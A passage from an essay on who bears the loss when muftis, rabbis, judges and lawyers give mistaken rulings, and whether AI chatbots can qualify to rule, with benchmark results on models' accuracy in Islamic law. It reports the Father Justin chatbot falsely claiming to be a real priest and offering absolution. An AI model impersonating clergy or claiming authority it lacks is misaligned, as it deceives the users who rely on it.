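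Another saying promises two rewards to a judge who reasons his way to the right answer and one to a judge who does his best and errs. Jurists applied it to muftis too, and some argued that a mufti should not be liable for an honest mistake, since God was unlikely to both reward and fine him for it. Their opponents answered that the reward is for the effort and does not settle who should bear the loss. That seems right, because the grocer's loss is the same however hard the mufti tried.

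Some jurists asked whether the mufti had only spoken or had also acted. Al-Dusuqi, an Egyptian Maliki who died in 1815, held a mufti who merely followed others' opinions liable for the loss if he had set himself up to give fatwas and had carried out the mistaken one himself. If he had only spoken, al-Dusuqi thought he deserved a rebuke, or a punishment if he had never studied. Abu Kaila would make an unqualified mufti pay only if he held an official post and carried out the fatwa himself. Otherwise he would leave the loss with the questioner and let the state punish the mufti. This is hard on people deceived by an impostor, because they would usually get no compensation.

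Hanafis also let the ruler ban a mufti who taught people tricks, such as renouncing Islam until their alms tax lapsed and then converting back. The ban might protect later questioners, but it did not compensate anybody.

### Rabbi Tarfon's cow

The Mishnah deals with the same problem in a passage translated in the Jewish Theological Seminary's *Bekhorot 4:4*. If someone who is not an authorised expert inspects a firstborn animal, declares it blemished and has it slaughtered, the owner must bury the carcass and the inspector must pay. An unauthorised judge who finds for the wrong side also pays from his own pocket, but a court-appointed expert does not.

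The passage then tells of Rabbi Tarfon, who ruled that a cow without a womb was unfit to eat and fed it to the dogs. The Sages later permitted such cows. The physician Todos testified that no cow or sow left Alexandria until its womb had been cut out, so that foreigners could not breed from it. The animals evidently survived. "There goes your donkey, Tarfon," said Tarfon, who expected to have to sell it to pay the owner. Rabbi Akiva told him that he owed nothing, because he was an expert appointed by the court. Tarfon's mistake had been about animals as much as about law, and more study of legal texts would not have corrected it.

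Maimonides turned this and other Talmudic cases into a scheme for judges. A judge could have a licence, normally from the exilarch, or the two parties could agree to accept him.

| Error | Expert? | Licensed or accepted? | What happens to the ruling | Who bears a loss that nobody can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts an explicit rule | Yes | Makes no difference | Reversed | The wronged party |
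| Contradicts an explicit rule | No | Accepted | Reversed | The wronged party |
| Misjudges a disputed point | Yes | Licensed or accepted | Reversed | The wronged party |
| Misjudges a disputed point | Yes | Neither | Stands if the judge handed over the property himself, otherwise reversed | The judge |
| Misjudges a disputed point | No | Accepted | Stands if the judge handed over the property himself, otherwise reversed | The judge |
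| Either | No | Not accepted, even if licensed | Void | The judge |

A licence alone did not make an ignorant judge's rulings binding. Maimonides classed such a judge with those who rule by force, and allowed either party to have the case heard again by a proper court even if the first ruling was correct.

Oddly, under this scheme an expert with neither a licence nor the parties' consent must pay if he misjudges a disputed point, but not if he overlooks a rule stated in the Mishnah. Maimonides excuses the second mistake because the judge caused the loss unintentionally, but that is also true of the first. Later rabbis argued about the details for centuries. Asher ben Jehiel, for example, rejected the idea that a ruling stands only if the judge has moved the property himself.

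### Should the expert be let off?

The Talmud allowed three laymen to hear disputes about debts, because people would stop lending if they had to find experts every time a borrower refused to pay. Someone then suggested that these laymen should not have to pay for their mistakes. According to Dafyomi.co.il, the reply was that this would discourage lenders even more, because an incompetent court could lose them their money without having to repay it.

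The best argument on the other side is that the expert often has no choice about judging. The medieval commentary *Nimukei Yosef* said that the Torah obliges an expert to hear cases, so his honest mistake is like something done under compulsion. Isserles extended this to the judges of his own day, whom communities appointed against their will. But he still required them to withdraw a ruling once they knew it was wrong, and to pay if they refused. The 17th-century commentator Shabbatai ha-Kohen objected that many authorities had held judges liable without making this exception.

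Modern judges have more protection than Maimonides allowed. In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's request to have her fifteen-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing, and the girl went into hospital believing that surgeons would take out her appendix. She learned that she had been sterilised only after she had married and failed to conceive. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the United States Supreme Court held that she could not sue him. American judges do not pay damages for their judicial acts, however careless or even malicious, unless they clearly had no jurisdiction at all.

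Courts justify this immunity by saying that a judge who feared lawsuits would favour whichever party seemed more likely to sue, and that the loser can appeal instead. Both reasons are persuasive for an ordinary trial. But the girl could not appeal against an order that nobody had told her about, so immunity removed the only remedy she had left.

Private lawyers have to pay for losses their carelessness causes. In *Smith v. Lewis* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld $100,000 in damages against a lawyer who had failed to claim a share of the husband's military pension for his client in her divorce. The law on these pensions was unsettled, and the court accepted that lawyers do not guarantee their opinions. But it said they must do reasonable research, and this lawyer had done almost none. A client also has to prove that she would have done better with proper advice. If the lawyer did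 the research and was still wrong, the client bears the loss.

In all these systems, the person who relied on a careful expert's honest mistake usually bears the loss. The systems differ over carelessness. A lawyer who misses a plain rule is liable, as is al-Isfarayini's qualified mufti, but Maimonides' licensed judge and the American judge are not. In deciding who was liable, al-Nawawi and Maimonides also gave much more weight than a modern court would to the expert's standing, and less to how hard he had looked for the answer.

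The fear that liability would paralyse experts can be tested, at least for advocates. English barristers long had immunity for what they did in court, on much the same grounds as judges. The House of Lords abolished it in *Arthur J S Hall v Simons* (2000), partly because Canadian courts had coped without it. This is weaker evidence about judges, who disappoint one side in every case, so many more people might want to sue them.

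Other arrangements can protect the expert without leaving the victim to bear the loss. Some Hanafi and Hanbali jurists required the public treasury to pay compensation when a judge's mistaken sentence killed or maimed someone. Lawyers' malpractice insurance similarly spreads the cost across all clients through their fees. However, few American states require lawyers to carry it, so a client can win a malpractice case and still collect nothing.

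### Whether the questioner was to blame

The tractate Horayot in the *Babylonian Talmud* begins with a court that wrongly permits something the Torah forbids, such as eating suet, the hard fat around an animal's organs. Someone who unwittingly broke such a law normally had to bring an animal to the Temple as a sin offering, but a person who relied on the court was exempt. A member of the court who knew that it had erred was not exempt if he followed the ruling anyway, and neither was a student able to decide the law for himself. Rava thought a student lost the exemption even if he had learning but reasoned badly, or reasoned well but lacked learning.

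The scholar's position is puzzling because sin offerings were only for unwitting sins, and he knew that the court was wrong. According to the Talmud, his mistake was about the duty to obey the Sages. *Horayot 2a-b* (2010) explains that he thought he had to follow them even when he was certain they had erred. It also gives the view of Hayyim ibn Attar, an 18th-century commentator, that such a scholar may neither publicly rule against the high court nor follow its mistake in his own life.

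The excuse also required that a person had actually relied on the court. Suppose the court has permitted suet, and a man eats some because he mistakes it for ordinary fat. Rav exempted him because he would have eaten it anyway under the court's ruling. Rabbi Yohanan did not, because the man's own mistake led him to eat it. People who generally ignored the court could not claim to have relied on it when a ruling suited them.

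The sage Samuel attributed the exemption to Rabbi Judah alone, and said that the other Sages required an offering even from someone who had trusted the court. In their view, the court's own offering, a bull, covered the people only if most of them had sinned. A later passage, in *Mishnayos Horayos Perek 1 Mishnah 4*, is harsher on people who trusted a dishonest court than on those who trusted a mistaken one. If the judges had known that their ruling was false, they could not bring an offering, since none was available for a deliberate sin, and everyone who had innocently obeyed had to bring his own.

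Muslim commentators discussed blame by interpreting a saying that the sin of a fatwa given without knowledge falls on the man who gave it. According to IlmHub's *What is a Fatwa & Who is a Mufti?*, Ali al-Qari took this to mean a mufti who had been negligent in his research. The questioner acted in good faith and is excused. Al-Munawi added that the saying does not apply to a qualified jurist who made a real effort. The Arabic can also mean that the sin falls on the person who sought the fatwa, in which case the sinner is someone who knowingly asks an unqualified man.

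For a long time, English and American criminal law was much less forgiving. Chin, Fontaine and colleagues note in *The Mistake of Law Defense and an Unconstitutional Provision* that at common law a defendant had no defence even if he had reasonably relied on government advice. In *Hopkins v. State* (1950), a Maryland minister was convicted for putting up signs to attract couples who wanted to marry, even though the local prosecutor had told him beforehand that this was legal.

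The *Model Penal Code*, a draft that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for states to adapt, makes an exception by giving a defence to anyone who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later proved invalid or wrong. The statement must be in a statute, a court decision, an administrative order or permission, or an interpretation by the officer or body responsible for that law. The defendant must prove the defence on the balance of probabilities. New Jersey's version, in the *2024 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2024), uses nearly the same words. The official commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *HRS 0702 0220* argues that someone who relies on such a statement is behaving as a law-abiding person should, and that society gains nothing by discouraging such reliance.

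Some courts derive a similar defence from the constitutional right to due process. According to the textbook chapter *§ 13.02 When Mistake-of-Law Is a Defense*, they ask who the official was, what point of law he got wrong and exactly what he said. A vague statement is not enough. The law firm Holland & Knight lists the case of a man who returned to the United States after an immigration form had seemed to allow him back after five years. He lost because the form did not expressly allow it.

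The defence does not cover a person's own misreading of the law. In *People v. Marrero* (1987), the defendant was a federal prison guard who had carried a loaded pistol into a Manhattan social club. He believed that New York's exemption for peace officers, which mentioned guards at "any penal correctional institution", included him. One judge agreed and dismissed the charge, but an appeals court reinstated it by three votes to two. New York's highest court also refused him the defence, because the statute was valid and he had misread it. Judge Bellacosa, writing for the court, described the defence as "a very narrow escape valve".

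It also doesn't normally cover advice from a private lawyer, who is not an official. Courts worry that people would otherwise look for a lawyer willing to approve whatever they wanted to do, which resembles the concern in the Talmud about questioners who went to a second sage. But the rule applies to honest clients too. Someone who follows a competent lawyer's mistaken advice can go to prison, though al-Qari would consider him blameless if the mistaken answer had come from a competent mufti.

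## Can a machine be qualified to issue a ruling?

The older rules on fitness, liability and blame all assume that a person gave the ruling. Chatbots now produce text that looks much like a fatwa or a responsum, and several religious bodies have had to decide whether people may act on it. Most have said no. Some cite faults in current software, which engineers may be able to fix, while others hold that only a human being, or only a member of the religious community, can give a ruling.

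### What Muslim institutions have decided

In fatwa 8784 of 22 September 2025, *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء*, Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, ruled that nobody may rely on AI applications to obtain a fatwa. He was answering a person who often took religious questions to several AI applications and had asked Dar al-Ifta al-Misriyyah, the state fatwa office, whether this was allowed. Ayyad reasoned that using AI for something lawful is lawful, because a tool takes the legal status of the purpose it serves. He also accepted that some applications perform as well as human experts at certain tasks. But he held that no program so far matches the flexibility of a mufti, who has all the necessary learning and fits the fatwa to the time, place and circumstances of the case.

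This reason would no longer apply if a program ever matched a good mufti. Mustafa Abdel Karim, an adviser to the Grand Mufti, went a little further on television in July 2026. According to the Egyptian news site Vetogate, he said that even a model that reports the jurists' views correctly is not fit to choose between them, because a fatwa requires understanding the questioner's situation. He recommended AI as an aid for researchers but not as a mufti for the public.

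In 2023, a conference of scholars from Nahdlatul Ulama, Indonesia's largest Muslim organisation, decided that Muslims may ask AI about religion but may not treat the answers as guidance to follow, according to the state news agency ANTARA. This rule is hard to keep because people mostly ask such questions when they have to act. It makes more sense if people use the chatbot as an index and take what it finds to a scholar.

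Other Indonesian bodies have given similar warnings. *MUI Canangkan Jihad Digital* (2026) reports that the Indonesian Ulema Council called for a "digital jihad" against the dangers of learning religion from AI without a teacher. Republika's *Kemenag* (2026) reports that the religious affairs ministry conceded that AI preachers are popular with young people but insisted that they cannot replace scholars.

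Muhammadiyah, the second-largest organisation, has built its own chatbot, ChatHPT. It launched the chatbot in Surabaya in November to give young people easier access to its religious decisions (Anwar, 2026, *Muhammadiyah Luncurkan Chat HPT, Generasi Muda Bisa Akses Putusan Tarjih*). HPT stands for *Himpunan Putusan Tarjih*, the collected decisions of the scholars who weigh competing legal views for the organisation. ChatHPT answers by referring to Muhammadiyah's official documents (Sumiyati, 2026, *Gak Kalah Canggih! Muhammadiyah Rilis ChatHPT*), but nobody may treat its answers as official fatwas (Berita Harian, 2026, *ChatHPT Muhammadiyah*).

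That disclaimer puts ChatHPT close to al-Nawawi's memoriser, who may read out an answer but not extend it. Scholars settled the decisions in advance, but no scholar reads the chatbot's reply before the questioner does. The hard cases will be questions the scholars never decided. ChatHPT stays within the memoriser's limits if it declines these and sends the questioner to a person. If it reasons from the nearest decision instead, it is doing what al-Nawawi reserved for muftis of a higher grade, despite the disclaimer.

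Commercial developers have less reason to stop there. The Star's *Zetrix AI launches NurAI chatbot* (2025) describes a Malaysian company's app that offers general guidance on Islamic law. Its premium features include inheritance calculators and medical ethics advice. The company also plans to sell the system to Islamic banks, halal certifiers and religious legal authorities. An inheritance calculator is fairly safe, because the shares are fixed and anyone can check the arithmetic. Advising someone on whether to withdraw a relative's life support requires applying the law to a particular patient, and al-Nawawi would have wanted a mufti to do that.

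Malaysian writers mostly draw the line where Abdel Karim does. Utusan Malaysia's *Bolehkah kecerdasan buatan menjadi mufti?* (2026) would let AI summarise debates, compare opinions and explain difficult terms, but not issue fatwas. *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, from the Malaysian university UMK, says that AI must never assume the mufti's authoritative function. *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion after comparing ChatGPT's answers with human fatwas. It found that ChatGPT leaned towards permitting things and relied on secondary sources instead of the recognised fatwa collections. These findings are good reasons not to use ChatGPT as a mufti today, but they do little to support a permanent ban, since a developer could give a system the right collections and test it for leniency.

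### Father Justin and the Catholic position

In April 2024 Catholic Answers, a lay organisation in California that explains and defends Catholic teaching, put a chatbot called Father Justin on its website, depicted as a man in priestly dress. Users soon reported that it had claimed to be a real priest living in Assisi, had told someone that parents could baptise a baby in the sports drink Gatorade, and had heard a confession and offered absolution. Within days the organisation removed the title and clerical clothes and presented the character as Justin, a lay theologian.

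The answer about Gatorade was an ordinary mistake. The Church requires real water for baptism, and a better model would have answered correctly. The absolution was a different kind of failure, because under canon law only a priest can absolve. It would have been invalid even if every word had been correct. Changing the character's clothes addressed the false claim to be a priest, but did not make the chatbot's answers about baptism more accurate.

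The Vatican set out its general view of AI in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two of its departments published in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval. The note describes AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. It also says that a human being, unlike a machine, is truly a moral agent, who makes free decisions and accepts their consequences.

Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025, has applied the same idea to particular cases. In an interview published that September, he said he had refused a request to authorise an artificial pope that would give people personal audiences online and answer their questions. In November he told American teenagers that AI would not judge between what is truly right and wrong. In February 2026 he asked the priests of Rome not to write their homilies with AI, because a homily shares the preacher's faith and AI has no faith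 to share.

Under these statements, a Catholic can still ask a chatbot whether diabetics must fast in Lent. The American bishops have already published the answer, and the chatbot only has to report it. The Catholic objection is strongest when the answer itself has an effect, as absolution and a penance do, and weakest when it passes on existing teaching.

### A new question for ChatGPT

Reporting settled law is the easier task. In *AI and Jewish Law*, Michael Broyde describes his 2023 test on a question that almost nobody had written about. Broyde is a law professor at Emory University and a former director of the Beth Din of America, a rabbinical court. He asked whether a *kohen*, a man of priestly descent, may give the priestly blessing in synagogue if he is married to another man. Broyde had concluded in his own article that Jewish law permits it and that a community could forbid it only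 as an exceptional measure.

He gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best public model, the sources from his article one at a time and had it translate them. None of the sources mentioned same-sex marriage. He then asked for an answer of about 500 words. According to GPT-4's answer, the sources generally allow priests who have sinned to give the blessing, except those who publicly break the Sabbath or marry women forbidden to priests. Traditional Jewish law treats sex between men as a serious sin, but nothing in the sources indicated that it changes a priest's status. The answer's conclusion was that a priest in a same-sex marriage "may technically still be allowed" to give the blessing.

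Broyde asked the model to try again and preferred its second answer, which stated the central distinction outright: a sin that only priests can commit may disqualify a priest, but this was a sin for any Jewish man. He still thought the answer left out the fact that three of the sources supported the same conclusion. When he asked for the best case against his own conclusion, the model produced the argument that the blessing might look like approval of the marriage. This idea, *marit ayin*, came from elsewhere, and the model used it in a way closer to its everyday use among Orthodox Jews than to its use in the Talmud.

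A colleague, Paul Wolpe, put the question to GPT-4 from his own account without supplying any sources. Broyde called the answer "almost worthless as a matter of Jewish law". So the model could work with texts on a point they did not cover, but it needed someone to choose the texts. Before Wolpe ran this comparison, Broyde's friend Steven Weiner had already objected that Broyde turned the job into something like reading comprehension by picking a few relevant sources out of an enormous literature.

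The length of the answer also seems to have affected its conclusion. When Broyde asked for 2,500 words, the model wrote that many authorities would probably consider the man ineligible. This would have given a questioner the opposite impression from the page-length answers, though the sources had not changed. Broyde thought the long answer was weaker than the short ones.

Broyde was also grading answers to a question he had already answered in print. When a specialised website, RavGPT, answered no, he called its answer well written but plainly wrong. Another rabbi might have marked it right. The test involved one question, one examiner and a model that OpenAI has since replaced, so it is weak evidence of how often today's systems are right. It does show that a machine could produce recognisable legal reasoning on a new point as early as 2023, which makes it harder to argue that machines can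 only look things up.

### Objections that a better machine could meet

In *AI Paskening Halacha*, Rabbi Chaim Hillel Raskin says that a rabbi who issues rulings must know the sources, the details of the question, and how to apply the law to the situation and religious level of the person asking. He thinks AI can help with the sources but has limited ability to assess the person. Because rulings depend on the person asking, rabbis often give conflicting answers to the same question, and some were already reluctant to answer certain questions by telephone or text message.

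A rabbi who takes a phone call from a stranger knows only what the caller tells him, and he finds out more by asking. Software can also ask questions, and Broyde reports Rabbi Hershel Schachter's suggestion that programmers could teach a model to ask and answer the right ones about need. People also tell chatbots who they are. Some Hasidic Jews do not eat matzah that has become wet during Passover, while many other Jews do, and Broyde found that ChatGPT gave different answers depending on which community he said he belonged to.

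A machine will not know what the questioner hides, or what a local rabbi has noticed over twenty years of living nearby. This knowledge is an advantage of the local rabbi, but a rabbi who answers a stranger by telephone lacks it too. It is therefore a reason to ask someone who knows the questioner, and it counts against human strangers about as much as against machines.

In *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings*, Michael Abraham, an Israeli rabbi who writes on philosophy, argues that an expert should set out the options that Jewish law allows and the "price" of each, and leave the choice to the questioner. The expert would then not assess the questioner at all, so a machine in that role would not need to know much about her. Broyde disagrees, because people are bad judges of whether their own need is great enough to justify a lenient opinion. For example, a family expecting guests on Friday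 evening will nearly always decide that it needs the half-salted meat.

Raskin also argues that a rabbi learns much of his skill from a teacher in a kind of apprenticeship, where he picks up his community's tradition and learns which minority opinions rabbis actually use. The Indonesian Ulema Council makes a similar point about *sanad*, the chain of teachers through whom a scholar received his learning. A model trained on books will miss whatever nobody wrote down. Developers could recover some of it by recording rabbis at work and having them correct the model's answers. But each teacher in a chain also vouches for a student he has watched for years. A panel of scholars could examine a system and vouch for it, but they would have to repeat the examination whenever the developer changed the model.

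Some Muslim writers say that ijtihad, a jurist's own effort to derive a rule, is by definition a human activity. An opinion article on PWMU.CO, a Muhammadiyah news site, proposes using AI as a partner that strengthens ijtihad, while humans use their wisdom to guard the moral and spiritual purposes of the law. If issuing a ruling requires this effort, no machine qualifies, because a machine does not strive for anything. But the effort matters mainly to the jurist, who earns a reward for it even when he is wrong, while the questioner needs a sound answer. Muftis in al-Nawawi's lowest grade hardly used ijtihad and could still give fatwas by reporting their school's positions. The argument therefore excludes machines from the higher grades at most.

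Rabbis also worry about rulings issued without understanding. Moshe Feinstein, a leading 20th-century American authority whom Broyde quotes, wrote that even a rabbi who finds a ruling in a book must understand it and reach his own decision before he repeats it. He cited a Talmudic saying that people who rule straight from memorised texts destroy the world. Broyde declines to say whether ChatGPT understands anything. Examiners can test for understanding if it means applying a rule to the right new cases and not to the wrong ones. They can't test for it if it means an inner experience of grasping the rule, though teachers can't check for that in students either.

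### Fear of God and answering for the ruling

Malik advised anyone about to answer a question to first picture himself before paradise and hell and consider how he would be saved. Fear of judgment was supposed to make a jurist careful, willing to say "I don't know", and able to resist a ruler who wanted a convenient fatwa. A machine might provide these practical benefits in another way. Developers can train a model to abstain, and it has no use for a bribe, though the company that runs it may well care about money and governments. If a system turned out to be more careful than God-fearing muftis, its lack of fear would be a poor reason to reject it.

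A person's ability to answer for a ruling is harder to replace. Rabbi David Cohen, whose view Broyde reports and largely shares, says that whoever decides a question must take religious responsibility for the decision. A model cannot repent, hire a crier to find the person it misled, or face God's judgment. It is unclear how the saying that blames an ignorant fatwa on whoever gave it applies when nobody gave it. The saying can also be read as blaming the person who sought the fatwa. That reading fits Nahdlatul Ulama's decision, under which a user who acts on the model's answer does wrong.

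Intention raises a similar problem. In *AI Authority and Intention in Religious Decision Making*, on the website of Singapore's Islamic council (MUIS), a Muslim interviewee compares generative AI with a radio. Both can support faith, but the interviewee thought AI was different because of *niyyah*, or religious intention. In Islamic teaching, intention changes the worth of an act. The Prophet said that a man who emigrates for God's sake and one who makes the same journey to marry a woman have done different things. A radio carries the words of a preacher who had an intention, but nobody intended the particular sentences a chatbot writes.

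Broyde offers a Jewish precedent for solving this. The matzah that Jews eat on the first night of Passover must be made by people who intend it for that purpose. When bakers began to use machines, rabbis who accepted machine-made matzah attributed the intention to the operator. Similarly, a rabbi who runs a chatbot could supply the intention and take responsibility for its rulings. The comparison is imperfect because the baker knows that the machine will produce matzah, while the rabbi doesn't know what people will ask the chatbot or what it will answer. The precedent fits much better if he reads each answer before it goes out, but then he is issuing the ruling and the machine has only drafted it.

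### Divine help

Many Orthodox Jews believe that God helps an upright rabbi to rule correctly. Raskin tells a story in which challengers tested Ezekiel Landau, an 18th-century rabbi of Prague, when he was young. Landau answered every question correctly except one that they had made up. In the story, God had not helped him with that question because no real person needed the answer.

The American rabbi Gil Student questions this argument in Jewish Vues' *Is an AI Posek Kosher?*. If God helps for the rabbi's sake, a machine has done nothing to deserve that help. But if God helps for the questioner's sake, the help might also come through a machine. The story of Landau fits the second explanation better, since he was just as deserving when he answered the invented question.

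The belief also gives no practical way to choose between a rabbi and a machine. God-fearing rabbis make mistakes, as Tarfon did about the cow. If help comes only with real questions, a test using invented ones would underrate rabbis, and a rabbi who lost to a machine could say so. People who accept the belief have a reason to prefer the rabbi that no improvement in software will remove, but those who don't accept it learn nothing about machines from it.

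### A law given to humans

Raskin's broadest argument is that God gave the law to the Jewish people, whose leaders have the power to decide it. He cites Deuteronomy's command to bring hard cases to the judges "in your days" and says that only a soul in a body can decide the law.

A Talmudic story supports him. Rabbi Eliezer disagreed with his colleagues about whether an oven could become impure. He performed miracles to prove his point, and a voice from heaven declared that the law was as he said. Rabbi Joshua replied that the law "is not in heaven", and the majority's view stood. If a heavenly voice could not overrule the sages, an extremely accurate computer presumably cannot either.

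Student reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of a ruling. Like Ritva, he holds that a rabbi who declares a doubtful chicken forbidden gives it a new religious status. Isaac of Corbeil, a 13th-century French rabbi, counted issuing rulings among the commandments. Student infers that only someone inside the covenant, who is bound by the law, can create a legal reality for others bound by it. On this view, a learned Jewish woman or even a child could do so in the right circumstances, but a learned gentile or a machine could not. Student would still let AI direct people to questions rabbis have already answered, or collect sources and suggest approaches for a rabbi.

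Better software would not answer this objection, but the objection depends on a disputed premise. On Rashi's view of second opinions, the ruling need not have changed anything about the chicken. Student also admits that he knows of no text that bars a gentile from ruling, and he presents his own explanation as a suggestion.

### Abraham's case for judging only the answer

Abraham thinks most of these objections confuse two kinds of authority. The ancient high court in Jerusalem had formal authority, so people had to obey it because of its position. Today's rabbis have no such power. People follow them as patients follow a doctor, because they know the law and are probably right. If a machine knows the law as well as a rabbi does, Abraham sees no objection in principle to relying on it. He uses the same distinction to answer Raskin's verse from Deuteronomy, which describes a central court,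 and the story of the oven, in which the sages were settling the law by majority vote.

Abraham argues mainly against Rabbi Yaakov Ariel, who said that only human thought can decide Jewish law. Ariel quoted Menashe Klein's opinion that a Torah scroll checked by a person who made a mistake is preferable to one checked by a computer that made none. Abraham finds this absurd. If Ariel is worried about errors, Abraham says, rabbis can test the machine by giving it cases, having experts judge the results, and setting it the examinations for ordination. If it passes, people may rely on it, as they rely on human rabbis who passed and also sometimes make mistakes.

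Readers of the column objected. Menachem took Ariel to mean that Jewish law follows human standards. A strict deduction might forbid breathing air full of germs, but the law was made for people, not for angels. Abraham replied that software might handle inexact subjects too, and that the only question is whether its answers are right. Nir said he would reject even a correct ruling from a machine, because whoever tells him his duty must be bound by the same duty. When a third reader asked about gentiles, Abraham said there is no such thing as a valid ruling, only people who know and people who don't, and that he would learn from a knowledgeable gentile he trusted to tell the truth.

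Abraham is persuasive about everyday questions with an answer in the books. If a woman wants to know how long to salt meat, a correct answer seems no worse for coming from a machine. His position is weaker where no answer is simply correct. He himself says that Jewish law often has no single definitive answer, and an examiner grading such a case will tend to reward answers like his own, as Broyde may have done. Expertise may also not have been enough for Rav to rule on blemished animals, because bystanders could have misapplied his decisions. A chatbot answers millions of people, so far more people could misapply what it tells them.

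Even if Abraham is right, his conclusion applies only to advice. He accepts that a community can give its local rabbi formal authority by consent, and remarks that it could equally appoint a cattle herder. So a community could presumably appoint a machine, but a company cannot give a machine that authority by putting it on the market.

### Taking a moral view on someone's word

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone should adopt a moral view just because a reliable adviser holds it, and this dispute would apply to a machine even if its answers were reliable. Few people see a problem with taking a stranger's word for the time of the next train, but many feel uneasy about someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so.

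Alison Hills uses that example in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Her character Eleanor enjoys meat, realises that eating it raises a moral question, and accepts a trustworthy friend's verdict instead of thinking it through. Hills allows that Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but says she lacks moral understanding, which includes the ability to explain the reasons in her own words and to draw the right conclusion about a similar case. If someone asked her about eggs or lobster, Eleanor would have to go back to her friend. Al-Nawawi's memoriser depended on his book in much the same way. Hills thinks understanding matters because a good person does the right thing for the right reasons, whereas Eleanor does it because somebody told her to.

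David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that this can put one's own moral character ahead of other people's safety. He imagines a man who has supported his country's wars at first and later regretted it, while a friend judged them correctly from the start. If the man insists on trusting his own judgment about a new war, he is more likely to help do a terrible wrong, and the victims would gain little from knowing that he had thought for himself. Karen Jones had argued earlier, in *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge* (1999), that people who are poor at noticing sexism should sometimes accept the word of those who notice it better.

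Both sides have a point, and which matters more seems to depend on the stakes. Enoch's argument is hard to reject when a mistake would seriously harm someone else and the adviser is clearly more reliable. The loss Hills describes is more serious when a decision is about how to live and mainly affects the person making it.

Hills's objection applies much less to questions of religious law than to personal moral questions. Someone who asks a rabbi how long to salt meat is asking what the law requires, and has usually already decided to live by that law. This is closer to asking a solicitor about a lease than to Eleanor's question. But a person who asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to move his mother into a care home has no code to consult, and he has to live with the reasons as well as the decision.

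A chatbot could do better than a mufti at giving reasons. Al-Nawawi discouraged questioners from asking for proof, whereas a chatbot will explain itself for as long as the user likes. If the user works through the reasons and can apply them to the next case, little of Hills's objection remains. This works only if the reasons are good, and a fluent explanation can satisfy a reader even if it is unsound.

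Sarah McGrath points out in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) that people can check a weather forecaster against the weather but have no independent way to check a moral adviser, because they can only compare the adviser's judgments with their own or other people's. Answers in religious law are easier to check. Jurists can look up a citation, see whether a school holds the position, and compare an answer with what recognised muftis have said. Abraham's proposed examination is therefore feasible for the question about salting meat, but nobody could set one for the question about the care home without first deciding which moral views are correct.

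## How accurate are AI systems on questions of religious and secular law?

Researchers test AI models on law with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. On the most recent benchmarks, leading models usually recognise the correct rule of Islamic law but do less well when they have to state it themselves. Companies have since released stronger models than any of those tested, so today's best systems would probably score higher, though the gaps between kinds of question may remain.

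### Recognising a rule and stating it

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on four-option questions about the Qur'an, the hadith and the law of the four Sunni schools. On the 3,200 scored law questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 89.1 percent right, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 85.9 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 72.7 percent. The much older GPT-3.5 got 45.2 percent, and random guessing would get 25 percent. The best models did worst on questions that required comparing schools, and none got more than 76.7 percent of those right.

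A model that can pick the right answer from four options may be unable to write one itself, as it must when people consult it. *SAHM* (Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,000 questions about money from official fatwa websites in seven Arab countries, asking each question once with options and once without. GPT-5 chose the right option 90.75 percent of the time, and an AI judge gave its written answers an average of 8.05 out of 10. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, chose correctly 64 percent of the time but averaged only 1.4 for its written answers. The two scales are not equivalent, but even after allowing for lucky guesses, the small model recognised about half the answers and could produce very few of them.

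Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026), in *IslamicTurathBench*, compared models with scholars of Islamic studies. Their 3,465 questions cover seven fields, of which law is one, and the law questions come from Shafi'i books, including al-Nawawi's own manual. The scholars answered a sample of 148. These are the average scores on that sample, out of 100:

| | Four options | Source passage supplied | Neither |
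|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of scholars | 88 | 63 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 93 | 77 |
| GPT-5.1 | 87 | 92 | 67 |

Gemini 3 Pro beat the scholars on every kind of question, but only narrowly on the kind most like an ordinary enquiry. The scholars were generalists answering questions in all seven fields, and a specialist in law would probably have done better on the law questions. The scholars scored surprisingly low when they had the passage in front of them, perhaps because their answers were too short to get high marks from the AI judges.

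Both models did far better when given the right passage, much as GPT-4 did when Broyde chose its sources. Searching before answering may therefore help chatbots, but only if the search finds the right passage. Two systems built for Islamic questions, Fanar-Sadiq and Islamic-RAG, scored about 60 on the full set of open questions, below GPT-5.1's 68.

### The missing condition

A mufti's answer often depends on a condition, such as the requirement that dates traded for dates be equal in weight. Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) found in *IslamicLegalBench* that models are weak on this sort of detail. They tested nine models on 718 questions they wrote from 38 law books, which span 1,200 years and seven Sunni and Shi'i schools.

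GPT-5 did best when the researchers included a few worked examples with each question. It was fully correct on 67.65 percent of questions and hallucinated on 21.25 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close, with 65.63 percent correct and the lowest hallucination rate, 19.18 percent. Llama 3.1 8B came last, with 31 percent correct. The researchers counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, along with partly right answers that contained something invented, so GPT-5's rate does not mean that it made up a source in a fifth of its replies.

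The overall scores can also mislead because they give 13 types of question equal weight, although one type has 267 questions and another has five. GPT-5 got 553 of the 718 questions right, or 77 percent, but 250 of those correct answers were to yes-or-no questions about whether a certain book discusses a certain topic. Llama 3.1 8B got 98 percent of these right and only 21 percent of the questions about who wrote the books, so answering yes every time would probably have been right in most cases. Without the yes-or-no questions, GPT-5's score falls back to 67 percent.

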